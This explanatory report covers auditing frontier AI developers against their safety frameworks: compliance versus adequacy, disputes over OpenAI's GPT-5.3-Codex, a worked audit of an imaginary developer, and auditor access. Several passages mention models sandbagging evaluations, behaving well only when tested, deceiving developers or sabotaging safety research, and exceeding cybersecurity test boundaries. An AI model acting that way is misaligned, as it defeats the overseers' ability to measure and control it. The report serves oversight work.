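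The company that gave its specialists two days to test its model fails an audit of whether it followed its framework, but it probably learned more about its model than the company that ran every quiz on time.

Judging adequacy involves more than one question. Stelling and colleagues distinguish audits of whether a company followed its procedures, the only kind Anthropic promised in 2024, from audits of whether its safeguards work and whether it identified and judged the risks correctly.

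### The case for each

A compliance audit has the practical advantage that its criteria already exist. The developer wrote them, so it has little basis for calling them unreasonable. Many findings are also easy to check. Two auditors with the same logs should agree on whether an evaluation took place before a release, and they don't have to settle how much a chatbot helps a novice make a pathogen, which experts dispute.

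An adequacy assessor can't avoid such disputes, and usually has no agreed pass mark either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that safety frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve developers on how well they defined the risk they would accept in terms an outsider could verify, and all scored below 25%. Even if an assessor could establish that a model carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe each year, most frameworks would not settle whether the model passed.

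The argument for adequacy assessments is that the public wants to know whether it is in danger, and a company can pass a compliance audit by promising little. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, complained that California's law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A compliance auditor also has nothing to test where a framework contains no promise. Nine of the twelve developers scored zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks, and the median score on measures against losing control of AI was 6%.

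Compliance remains important despite these strong arguments. Even an excellent framework protects nobody if staff ignore it. An adequacy assessor who has read only the framework is judging a plan, so someone still has to check whether the company carried it out.

### A clause that nothing could breach

Some framework clauses are worded so that a developer cannot break them. Homewood and colleagues quote one from Anthropic's 2025 policy, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic would have complied even if it had consulted no one. xAI's February 2025 framework committed it to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by the August version the wording was "we may notify". A finding that either company complied with its clause would be accurate but useless. Homewood and colleagues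 want companies to replace such wording with conditions that trigger a specific action, such as a test result that obliges them to consult an expert.

A clause with two plausible readings is harder to deal with. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. The company replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, which it judged GPT-5.3-Codex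 to lack.

OpenAI has some support on the wording. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability when OpenAI uses a model widely inside the company, but added "probably", so at least one careful reader was unsure long before the dispute. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and found no ambiguity. The best argument seems to be the Midas Project's fallback, that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. OpenAI instead published its interpretation in the safety report that accompanied the release.

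An auditor with access to internal documents could find out when OpenAI's staff first adopted the narrower reading. If they wrote it down months before the model reached High, the company was probably applying its rule in good faith. If the reading first appeared afterward, it would look more like an excuse. If the documents don't settle this, Homewood and colleagues would let the reviewer report that compliance cannot be determined rather than guess.

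An adequacy assessor could ignore the wording and ask whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed the safeguards. But this would be hard to determine, because OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. OpenAI's 2025 framework update listed long-range autonomy among the research areas for which the company was still developing evaluations. The narrower reading therefore made a safeguard depend on long-range autonomy, which nobody could measure well.

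### A framework amended just in time

A developer that is about to break a rule in its safety framework can change the rule first. An auditor who checks only for compliance will then find no breach, because the audit applies the version in force at the time.

It is usually hard to prove why a developer changed its framework. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop evaluating models for their powers of persuasion under its framework. Recent models had already reached "medium" for persuasion, the second of four levels at the time. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including restricting political campaigning with its tools and investigating influence operations. That may have been a sensible reorganization, but a compliance auditor could not judge whether the new measures are as good as the old ones, because that is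 a question of adequacy.

Other amendments leave a rule in place but make it less precise. Google DeepMind's framework once had a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The next version compared progress only with "historical rates". A company whose models had doubled the pace could more easily deny reaching the new threshold than the old one. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell whether such a change reflects learning or weakening unless the company explains it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally and explained why at length, so readers can judge the decision even though the commitment is gone.

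eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced a revision of its framework in August 2026. The company was still working out whether Astra was Critical. At that point, a company is most likely to discover that its rules are out of date, but it also has the most to gain from loosening them.

One remedy would be for auditors to check the company's conduct against both the old and new versions of its framework, and to report anything that only the new version allows. This takes little extra work and does not require the auditor to decide which version is better. The comparison would sometimes embarrass a company for fixing a bad rule, so the report should include the company's reasons for the change.

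### A test that has stopped being informative

A company can also follow a rule that no longer serves its purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company's earlier tests for disallowed content had become "relatively saturated", meaning that models scored so well that the results no longer showed much progress. OpenAI wrote harder ones. If a framework had specified the old tests, the developer could have kept running them, its models would have kept passing, and a compliance auditor would have found nothing wrong.

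Saturation does the most harm when a high score counts as evidence of safety. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, a high score indicates greater risk, so saturation pushes the company toward caution. GPT-5.3-Codex passed the thresholds on all three tests, and OpenAI treated the model as High capability despite lacking definitive evidence that it was. The tests are less useful for judging later models. On the one that involves finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and its predecessor 87%, so even a far more capable successor could gain only ten points.

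Audits can make this problem worse. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that once a measure becomes a target, people work toward the measure and lose sight of its purpose. A developer that expects auditors to check whether it ran a named test has a reason to keep the test and little reason to ask whether it still works. The framework could instead require a test that can show whether the model has reached the threshold. That rule would not become outdated, but checking it takes scientific judgment, so the auditor would again be assessing adequacy. Framework writers therefore face a trade-off between rules that are easy to check and rules that stay relevant.

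### Confirming a result or testing it another way

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of frontier developers, distinguishes outsiders who confirm a developer's own assessment from outsiders who test the developer's safety claims by different methods, a function it calls "robustness". Its report does not cover regulatory compliance assessments or broader auditing, but the distinction helps show what evidence an auditor would need to spot an outdated test.

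Confirmation can take several forms, which OpenAI's cybersecurity tests illustrate:

- **Replication:** An outsider reruns the web-application test with the same prompts and scoring. This could expose a scoring error. It would not reveal that web applications are only a small part of cyber risk, a limitation OpenAI itself acknowledges.
- **Methodology review:** An outsider examines the design of the test and asks whether it measures the danger. The reviewer would notice the narrow focus, and also that OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical problems. Mistakes that emerge only when someone runs the test would go unnoticed.
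- **Holistic review:** An outsider follows the whole argument from the test results to the decision to release. The weakness here is that documents describe how safeguards should work, and they may work differently in practice.

In a test for robustness, the outsiders choose the method. OpenAI's simulated networks lack the active defenses and monitoring of a well-protected target, so an outside team might build a network that has them and see how far the model gets. Other outsiders might attack the safeguards as a criminal would. If their results match the developer's, they support the developer's claim much more strongly than a repeat of the original test would. But few people have the skills for this work, and without technical standards, one team's results are hard to compare with another's.

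The Forum also describes a third function, supplementation, in which outside experts help the developer carry out its own assessment. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test that the company's staff could not. Such help can improve the assessment, but it isn't an independent check on it.

Confirmation overlaps with a compliance audit because it can include checking whether evaluations met the company's internal requirements. Confirmation and robustness testing also provide evidence about adequacy, but neither shows whether managers acted on the results. The Forum's members are the companies being assessed, and its report leaves them to decide when outside assessment is appropriate.

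### Positions in between

An auditor could go beyond compliance and assess the quality of the developer's reasoning without deciding how much risk is acceptable. This would apply the Forum's holistic review to a framework decision. The auditor accepts the company's goal and checks whether its conclusion follows from its evidence. Common mistakes include ignoring contrary results and treating a lack of evidence for a danger as proof that it doesn't exist.

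GPT-5.3-Codex would have been a good subject for this kind of audit. In cybersecurity, OpenAI treated the model as High because it could not rule that level out. On long-range autonomy, it had no definitive test, but it concluded from substitute tests and expert judgment that the model did not reach the threshold. An auditor would ask why uncertainty led to caution in one case and not in the other. OpenAI may have had a good answer, perhaps that the model was far below the autonomy threshold. The Midas Project doubts this, noting that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Even if a company's reasoning holds up under this kind of audit, the goal it is reasoning toward may be too lax.

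Another option is to audit every developer against the same outside standard. This turns part of the adequacy question into a compliance question, because someone other than the company has written the criteria. It also lets readers compare companies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides part of such a standard by setting criteria that signatories' frameworks must meet. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use regulations and industry best practice alongside a company's own policies, but they found no universally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier AI. They also warn that traditional standards take years to update, while AI capabilities change within months. A company could therefore fully meet the standard and still be unprepared for its newest model.

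The easiest improvement is for auditors to list the commitments they could not audit. Homewood and colleagues suggest requiring reviewers to flag commitments that need a more precise definition. Suppose a framework has 40 commitments, and the company kept 25, broke 3, and wrote the other 12 too vaguely to judge. A report that gave only the first two figures would make the company look about 90% compliant. Adding the third would show that the auditor could confirm the company had kept fewer than two-thirds of its commitments. Vague drafting would then count against the company. The list would not show whether the 25 kept commitments were the ones that mattered, but any auditor could start producing it now, without waiting for better science or a new law.

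### Who decides what is good enough

At present, developers mostly decide for themselves whether their frameworks are good enough. Where they define acceptable risk by comparison with competitors, if one company lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs without appearing to take more risk than the market leader.

Governments have a better claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, since the public would bear the harm. Brundage and colleagues mention proposals in which a government sets a limit on risk in certain areas and private institutions work out how to keep companies below it. They don't endorse a particular approach, but they recommend creating a nonprofit to oversee the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. Government would have the final say over the nonprofit's standards. Those standards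 could define competent audit work, but that alone would not determine how much risk society should accept.

Even if a legislature set a limit, such as a 1% yearly chance of an AI system causing more than $500 million in damage, assessors could disagree about whether a developer met it. One might estimate the developer's risk at 0.3% and another at 3%, and each could defend the estimate. The developer would pass with one and fail with the other. The limit would still confine their disagreement to the size of the risk. Without it, they might also disagree about how much risk is too much, and readers might not notice that this was why the verdicts differed.

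If nobody else sets a standard, auditors will end up setting one. An auditor who has to say whether OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk, as its framework requires, must either accept the company's judgment or decide what counts as sufficient. Auditors understand the technology better than most legislators do, and if they published their reasons, they might build up precedents that legislators could later adopt. But nobody chose them to decide what risks the public should run. Audit firms would also set different standards, and Brundage and colleagues warn that overly flexible standards encourage companies to shop for a favorable opinion.

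It would help to give separate verdicts on whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework is good enough, as the FRONTIER Act would by requiring separate reviews. If an auditor gives a single verdict, a clean record on procedure can hide a weak judgment about risk. An auditor who assesses adequacy without an official standard should state in the report what level of risk they treated as acceptable, so that a reader who would accept less can disregard the verdict and still use the evidence.

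## How would a compliance audit be carried out?

Homewood and colleagues found no practical guidance on checking whether a developer follows its safety framework, so they wrote their own. They describe six choices in designing an audit and suggest three options for each.

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive | Other options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and a firm that evaluates AI models | A Big Four firm and specialists in several fields | Consulting, AI audit, security audit or law firms |
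| What they see | Structural sources | Structural and procedural sources, plus staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical sources | Any other mix of these sources |
| How they judge compliance | Grade the framework's own wording | Check a short list of controls | Check a detailed list of controls | Score how mature each process is |
| What outsiders learn | That a review took place | The overall result; key stakeholders also get a summary | A summary; key stakeholders also get detailed results | Nothing, or a detailed report with planned fixes |
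| What a bad result delays | Nothing | Certain actions, until the company complies in a few key areas | Certain actions, until it complies in a broader set of key areas | Certain actions, until it complies in every area |
| When | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months | After set events, such as a release |

Structural sources, such as organization charts and board minutes, show how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources include approval emails and internal reports. Reviewers gather operational evidence by interviewing staff, sitting in on meetings or watching someone carry out a task from start to finish. Technical sources include system logs, evaluation results and the models themselves.

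A company might promise to keep its safety case, the argument that a model is safe, accurate after release. That promise is hard to grade as it stands, so Homewood and colleagues break it into controls, which are specific policies, processes or technical measures that change a risk. Examples include naming two employees to monitor the safety case and reviewing threats every quarter. The reviewer marks each control yes or no. Homewood and colleagues also considered a maturity scale, which scores a process from one to five. They left it out of their three versions of the review because the company would have to define several levels of performance, and a compliance review needs only one.

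Companies can mix the columns, but some combinations make little sense, such as hiring model evaluators to read organization charts. Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage the minimalist or the more ambitious version in their first review. Outsiders would learn very little from the minimalist version, though. A reviewer could confirm from charts and minutes that a company has a safety officer, but probably not when that officer approved a particular model.

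The audit that the Illinois General Assembly has mandated doesn't match any one column. It is annual, and the auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" to conduct it. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the whole report, which is more than the comprehensive version requires. But the Act does not require a developer to delay anything after a bad result, so in that respect it is minimalist.

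### Turning a promise into tests

Suppose that Alder, an imaginary developer, falls under the Illinois law and has this sentence in its framework: "Before any internal deployment of a new frontier model, we will complete a biological-risk evaluation, and the Chief Safety Officer will approve the deployment in writing." In January 2029, an auditor begins examining Alder's conduct during 2028.

Accountants already have *AT Section 601*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) for checking whether an organization complied with a law, rule or contract. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards but doesn't specify which ones, so an accounting firm might well start with this one.

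Under the PCAOB standard, Alder's management has to evaluate the company's compliance and should give the auditor a written statement of the result, such as "Alder complied with its framework throughout 2028." Management can't base that statement solely on the auditor's work, so Alder has to look through its own records first. If management refused, the auditor would normally withdraw, but because the law requires this audit, the auditor would instead decline to give an opinion, unless the evidence was strong enough to conclude that Alder had not complied.

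The standard also distinguishes an examination from an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement. In an examination, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company complied. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the auditor carries out a list of checks that the report's intended users have accepted, and reports the findings without an opinion. An Illinois auditor must say whether the developer substantially complied, which calls for something like an examination. A company commissioning a voluntary audit could choose the more limited agreed-upon procedures and still tell the public that it had passed an audit.

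The auditor settles what Alder's sentence means before opening any logs. "Internal deployment" could start when the first researcher tries the model or when the whole company has it. The auditor and Alder agree in writing that it starts when anyone outside the training and evaluation teams can use the model for ordinary work. Brundage and colleagues recommend fixing questions and criteria in advance so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results. Doing so would have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI and its critics argued over what a rule meant after the model had been released.

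The auditor then splits the sentence into questions with yes-or-no answers.

| Test | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Did Alder evaluate every new model that it used internally? | Access logs for all models, compared with evaluation records |
| Did it finish each evaluation before internal use began? | Timestamps in the evaluation and access logs |
| Did the evaluators test the version that employees later used? | Version numbers in both sets of logs |
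| Did the Chief Safety Officer approve each deployment in writing? | The approvals |
| Did each approval come before internal use began? | Timestamps from the approval system and access logs |

Ideally, Alder would have written these controls itself before 2028 began, so that its staff could follow them all year.

None of the tests covers the quality of the evaluation. Alder promised "a biological-risk evaluation" without saying how thorough it would be, so a short quiz might satisfy the clause. Checking whether the evaluation supported the company's conclusions would require the kind of confirmatory assessment that the Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes. A compliance auditor can at least point out that the clause sets no minimum level of thoroughness.

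### What the logs and the staff reveal

The auditor starts with the access logs, lists every model that Alder's employees used in 2028, and looks for each model's evaluation and approval. If the auditor started with Alder's file of approvals instead, the audit would miss any model that nobody had approved.

The logs show four new models. Alder evaluated and approved three of them before anyone used them. The fourth, a coding model, has the right paperwork but in the wrong order:

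- **March 6:** 300 employees get access to the model.
- **March 13:** Alder finishes the biological-risk evaluation.
- **March 15:** The Chief Safety Officer approves internal deployment.

The model was therefore in internal use for nine days before the sign-off, and the evaluation was unfinished for the first seven. The auditor takes the approval date from the approval system rather than the form, because anyone can type an earlier date on a form.

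Logs can show the order of events but not the reason for it, so the auditor interviews the people involved. A release engineer says that a product team with a deadline asked for early access, and that Alder's software does not check for an approval before it makes a model available. Another engineer says the Chief Safety Officer heard about the early access on March 14. The officer confirms this and admits signing the next day without noting that employees were already using the model.

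Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may hold back because they fear retaliation or worry about breaking confidentiality agreements. They suggest interviewing employees privately, without managers present, and having managers tell them explicitly what they should share with the reviewer.

### Is a nine-day gap material?

A deviation is material if it is large enough to matter to someone relying on the report. Alder can reasonably argue that this one is not material, because the evaluation put the model well below the company's threshold for biological risk, nobody outside Alder had access, and the gap was short.

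This defense is weak because nobody at Alder knew the result on March 6. The company made the promise so that employees would not use a model before anyone knew whether it was dangerous, and for a week employees used one without that knowledge. If the result had been bad, Alder would have given 300 people a dangerous model. The cause also counts against the company, because its software would allow the same thing to happen with the next model. The officer responsible for the rule also knew about the breach and left no record of it. The auditor should call this deviation material.

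An auditor could reasonably reach a different judgment, and treat the gap as a minor lapse, if Alder had finished the evaluation on March 3 and only the signature was late. The number of days is a poor guide on its own, because one day with an untested model could be worse than a month spent waiting for someone to sign off on good results.

Other auditors might disagree, so the report should give the reasoning as well as the verdict. A reader who thinks a good test result excuses the delay can then discount the finding.

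### The company's response and the auditor's conclusion

The auditor sends Alder a draft. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have designated opportunities to correct errors, supply missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions. They also want auditors to document these exchanges, so that readers can see what the company objected to and how the auditor responded.

Alder first objects that 60 of the 300 employees with access belonged to the evaluation team and were supposed to have it. The auditor confirms this against the staff list and changes the figure to 240. Alder also argues that the early use was a pilot, not a deployment. The auditor rejects this because the definition they agreed on in January covers any ordinary work outside the training and evaluation teams. Without an agreed definition, the auditor could have reported Alder's interpretation and attributed it to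 Alder. For agreed-upon procedures, the PCAOB standard provides wording for this, which begins "We have been informed that, under [name of entity]'s interpretation".

Finally, Alder maintains that the deviation was immaterial because the model turned out to be safe. This is a disagreement about judgment, so the auditor keeps the finding and prints the objection. The conclusion might read:

> Alder put four new frontier models into internal use in 2028. It complied with its pre-deployment clause for three of them. For the fourth, 240 employees outside the training and evaluation teams had access from March 6. Alder finished the biological-risk evaluation on March 13, and the Chief Safety Officer approved the deployment on March 15. We consider this a material deviation. Management disagrees, and we include its response in full. We did not assess whether the evaluation was a good enough test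 of biological risk.

The auditor still has to say whether Alder substantially complied overall. The Illinois Act does not specify whether a single material deviation rules that out. If Alder kept its other commitments, the auditor could find that it substantially complied except in this case. A headline that gave only the overall verdict would then omit the most important finding. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company publishes a summary, the auditor should attest that it is fair. Illinois does not require this, although readers there can compare the summary with the redacted report.

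Under the PCAOB standard, a compliance report does not determine whether an organization broke the law, though it may help lawyers decide. The Illinois attorney general would have to decide separately whether to sue.

### Annual reviews and reviews after an event

Suppose the auditor delivers the report in April 2029 and Alder publishes it in May. The public then learns about the lapse 14 months after it happened. By then, Alder may have replaced all four models and deployed several new ones with the same faulty software.

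With an annual cycle, outsiders know when to expect a report, and the company can't wait for a flattering moment to commission one. Annual reviews also suit things that change slowly, such as whether the safety officer has real authority. But Homewood and colleagues point out that staff may behave better when they know a review is coming and relax afterward.

Reviews triggered by an event use the same tendency, because staff then follow the rules most carefully when the risk is highest. But the right event is hard to choose. If Alder released its coding model to the public in May 2028, a review at release would have found the breach two months after it happened, which is much sooner than 14 months but still too late to prevent it. A review triggered by a safety incident would never have happened, because there was no incident. The best trigger for this clause would be the first internal use,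 but a team that skips the safety officer's approval will probably also fail to notify the auditor.

For a rule about dates, an automatic check would work better. A program could compare the access logs with the list of approvals every hour and alert both Alder and the auditor when a model was in use without approval. It would have caught the breach on March 6. Brundage and colleagues propose combining deep reviews once or twice a year, extra reviews after releases and incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Automation would not help with questions of judgment, such as whether an evaluation was thorough enough.

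Homewood and colleagues recommend annual reviews even in their comprehensive version, because they doubt that more frequent ones would be worth the cost. That is plausible for a full review with interviews, but less persuasive for a few simple checks on each new model, particularly at a company that introduces several a year.

Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and to lapse when those change materially. This suits an adequacy assessment better than a compliance audit, because later changes do not alter what Alder did in March 2028. A reader's belief that Alder is still keeping its promises can become outdated, however, so a compliance report should prominently state the period it covers.

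Breaches can also occur between the end of that period and the date of the report. Suppose an engineer mentions in February 2029 that Alder switched on another unapproved model in January. For agreed-upon procedures, the PCAOB standard has auditors consider reporting later breaches they happen to learn about, but they do not have to search for them. An AI auditor should do the same, since the next report is a year away.

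The FRONTIER Act, the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would keep the compliance audit annual but add more frequent adequacy assessments for the largest developers. These are companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a federally licensed private body, to report at least every six months. If new information invalidated an earlier favorable finding, the IVO would have seven days to file a supplemental report. The Under Secretary for AI Security could order an extra assessment at any time, such as after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model. The developer's follow-up report to the Under Secretary would have to summarize whether the IVO thought the developer was following its framework, so officials would also hear about compliance at least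 twice a year.

### What should follow an adverse finding

Alder needs to change its software so that employees cannot use a model until someone has recorded an approval. The auditor should then test the change without waiting for the next annual audit, perhaps by trying to switch on a harmless dummy model without approval. Until the change passes, Alder should hold back new internal deployments, or at least have someone outside the product teams check each approval by hand. It can keep using the coding model, which it has since evaluated and approved.

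Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies decide before a review which actions they would delay after a bad result, and in which areas. This is sensible because a company that already knows the result also knows what it would lose by delaying. However, they acknowledge that a company in a hurry to resume work may make an inadequate repair, which is a good reason to have the auditor test the repair. Another weakness is that they would let the company act only on the findings it agrees with. Alder does not agree that its lapse was material, so it could carry on without any delay and not break its promise.

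In a voluntary audit, nobody outside the company could overrule that decision unless a contract gave them the right. Alder's board could insist on the repair if it saw the full report. Customers and insurers could threaten to leave, but only if they learned about the finding.

In Illinois, the auditor can recommend a repair, but the Act does not require the developer to make it. The attorney general could sue Alder for breaking its own framework, but the Act's penalty section provides only for fines and does not mention court orders to fix the problem. If Alder ignored the recommendation and the same thing happened again, the maximum fine would triple, so Alder has some reason to repair the software.

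The FRONTIER Act would give the government more power over Alder. The bill's daily penalties could add up to $9 million for the nine-day gap. The US attorney general could also ask a court to order Alder to comply with its framework, and so could state attorneys general who had opted in to receive incident reports under the bill. A judge could then require Alder to get approval before each deployment and penalize it for contempt if it disobeyed.

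If Alder were one of the largest developers, it would also have 14 days after an adverse adequacy assessment to tell the IVO how it was carrying out the recommended corrections. The IVO would have another seven days to say whether those steps were adequate, and its opinion would reach the Under Secretary within 30 days of the original report. The bill sets no specific penalty for rejecting a recommendation, so whether developers had to follow one would depend largely on the rules the bill instructs the Under Secretary to write on when corrective action is mandatory.

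The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Alder's nine-day gap would not justify a suspension, because the model turned out to be well below the danger threshold. If the evaluation had put the model above the threshold and Alder had kept using it, the IVO might have had to refer the case to the Secretary.

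## What must auditors be allowed to see?

Alder's auditor found the nine-day gap from access logs, approvals and a few interviews, without using the coding model. That evidence was enough because the promise concerned what employees did and when. Checking a promise about what a model can do, or about halting its development, requires other evidence, some of it much more sensitive.

### Records and people

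Documents and decision records let an auditor check whether a developer kept its promises about who makes decisions. To check who decided to release Astra, an auditor would want the recommendation from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the test results behind it and leadership's dated reply. Brundage and colleagues would also give auditors meeting notes, incident reports and internal risk assessments. Without such records, an outsider can't tell whether leadership overruled a warning.

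Interviews help most with promises that leave few written records, such as a promise that the safety officer can stop a release. An organization chart might show that the officer reports to the chief executive, but not that the officer has never dared to say no. Because people misremember and protect themselves, the auditor should compare what they say with the records.

Auditors need evaluation results and full logs, not just summary scores, to check whether the company tested its models as promised. When Anthropic left step-by-step reasoning out of some of its tests, an auditor would have had to read the prompts and the model's full answers to discover the omission. The logs also need to cover every run. If staff ran a test five times and reported only the lowest score, the logs might be the only record of the other four results.

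### The models

An auditor can check promises about safeguards by using a model through its normal interface, testing whether the model refuses dangerous requests and whether filters catch what it lets through. The version matters because an auditor who saw only an early one could miss that engineers later loosened a filter. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, assesses versions as close as possible to the one the developer will release, with the same tools and reasoning settings.

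An auditor checking whether a model meets OpenAI's High threshold in biology needs a version without safeguards, because the threshold depends on how much the model could help a novice, and refusals reveal little about that. This version is often a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. Without it, the auditor can't tell whether the model is incapable of helping or is only prevented by its safeguards. The difference would matter if someone stole the weights or got around the filters.

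Some outside testers already have this access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how cybersecurity and biosafety testers tried models with and without safeguards before release. Several other organizations could read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This let them look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

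The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that rates AI companies, reports in *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) that no outside tester of GPT-5 had more than three weeks of continuous access before release. That is enough time to run existing tests but leaves little time to design new ones.

The deepest access is to a model's internals, meaning its weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while working on an answer. Without them, an auditor can examine only the model's behavior, and a model that recognizes a test may behave well during it. Access to the internals could therefore help an auditor check a developer's promise to guard against models that deceive the developer. An auditor who can also fine-tune the model (train it further) can find out how easily someone who stole it could remove its safeguards. How much the internals add depends on methods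 for interpreting them, which are still immature.

An auditor can easily check that the released model is the one that passed the tests, as the developer promised, without seeing the weights. The auditor compares cryptographic hashes of the two models' weight files, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a file. Company staff can compute both hashes while the auditor watches.

### Internal use and computing power

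Many developers use models internally before releasing them, and may never release some of them. An outsider who sees only public products may not know that these models exist. To check a promise about internal deployment, an auditor needs a list of every model in use, what each has permission to do, and the logs from any system that monitors it. Testing the internal version would also help, because it may have fewer filters and more tools than the one customers get.

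Computing records are the best check on a promise to stop training. OpenAI could give an auditor a list of Astra's training runs in August, but the auditor would still have to verify that the list was complete. Brundage and colleagues propose "compute accounting", which tracks how a company uses its computing power so that large undisclosed runs would stand out.

Suppose a company's chips ran for 10 million hours in a month, and its lists of training runs, experiments and customer use account for 9 million. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the missing million hours come to about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly 1% of the American threshold for a frontier model, so the company could not have trained a new one in those hours. It might have done more reinforcement learning on an existing model, which a pause is supposed to prevent. Brundage and colleagues concede that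 compute accounting is technically difficult, and that less thorough audits will have to trust a company's claims about computing power.

### After the argument over query-only access

Stephen Casper and co-authors argued in 2024 that "black-box" access, in which outsiders can only send a model questions and read its answers, was insufficient for a rigorous audit. They wanted auditors to see the model's internals and information about its training and safeguards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defense think tank RUSI, summarizes their argument against relying on black-box access. Testers can try only a limited number of questions, and their choice of questions reflects their own assumptions. They may also misjudge why a model answered as it did, because they don't know how its developer designed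 it.

Developers have since given some outsiders more than query access, as OpenAI did for GPT-5 and Anthropic is doing for METR. The EU's code of practice commits signatories to giving outside evaluators sufficient access, including to internals and unprotected models where appropriate, but does not define "sufficient". In April, the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed a more specific draft EU act covering weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a developer's employees have. The draft concerns the European Commission's power to evaluate models, so a private auditor could not rely on it.

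Evaluators have also started to set their own minimum conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organizations, has a standard for sufficient access and resources, AEF-1, which SecureBio helped write. A small nonprofit can cite such a standard when a developer offers less, although the developer could still look for a less demanding tester. Developers may also accept more disclosure. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls for assessments to state which system the testers examined, which tools it had and what resources were available.

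The remaining disagreement is mostly about how deep access should go and on what terms. Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard, and recommend that everyone adopt the same vocabulary. They use three levels, which are separate from Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels:

- **AL1 (black-box):** Evaluators can query the model and read basic documentation.
- **AL2 (grey-box):** They also get partial access to internals, the ability to fine-tune, and more detail on training and test results.
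- **AL3 (white-box):** They get full access to weights, activations and training data, along with comprehensive records of how the developer built the model.

These levels suit model evaluations better than compliance audits, since even a complete copy of Alder's coding model would not have revealed the company's lapse.

### What developers have reason to protect

Developers are right to worry about who can access their model weights. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers unrestricted access to the files of its LLaMA model, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. But an auditor rarely needs a copy of the weights. Hurel and colleagues recommend environments that block exports, passwords that expire automatically, logs of each session, and security screening for evaluators' staff.

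Hurel and colleagues mapped the risks by holding three workshops in late 2025 and drawing on 39 experts from AI companies, testing organizations, government and cybersecurity. They rated each kind of access against eight threats. A "high" rating means the attack would be significantly harder without that access, not that the attack is likely.

| What the evaluator can do | Threats rated high |
|---|---|
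| Query the model | Bypassing its safeguards |
| See evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| See training data | Reconstructing the developer's methods; accidental exposure |
| Read the model's internals | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
| Change the model's internals | Tampering; bypassing safeguards; real-world misuse; access that continues after it should end |

The ratings are encouraging for compliance audits because Hurel and colleagues judge queries and evaluation results to be the least risky kinds of access overall, and compliance auditors need evaluation results far more often than weights. But the ratings do not cover board minutes, approval records or interviews, which matter just as much to these auditors. Google supported the study, and the ratings are expert judgments rather than counts of incidents, so they are more useful for choosing precautions than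 for deciding whether an audit is too dangerous.

The study also focuses on people who steal or mishandle a model, rather than on models that misbehave. Three months after the study was published, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests. Some tests of this kind lower a model's safeguards, so an auditor running one needs strong containment as well as trustworthy staff. Using the developer's facilities may be safer if their containment is better.

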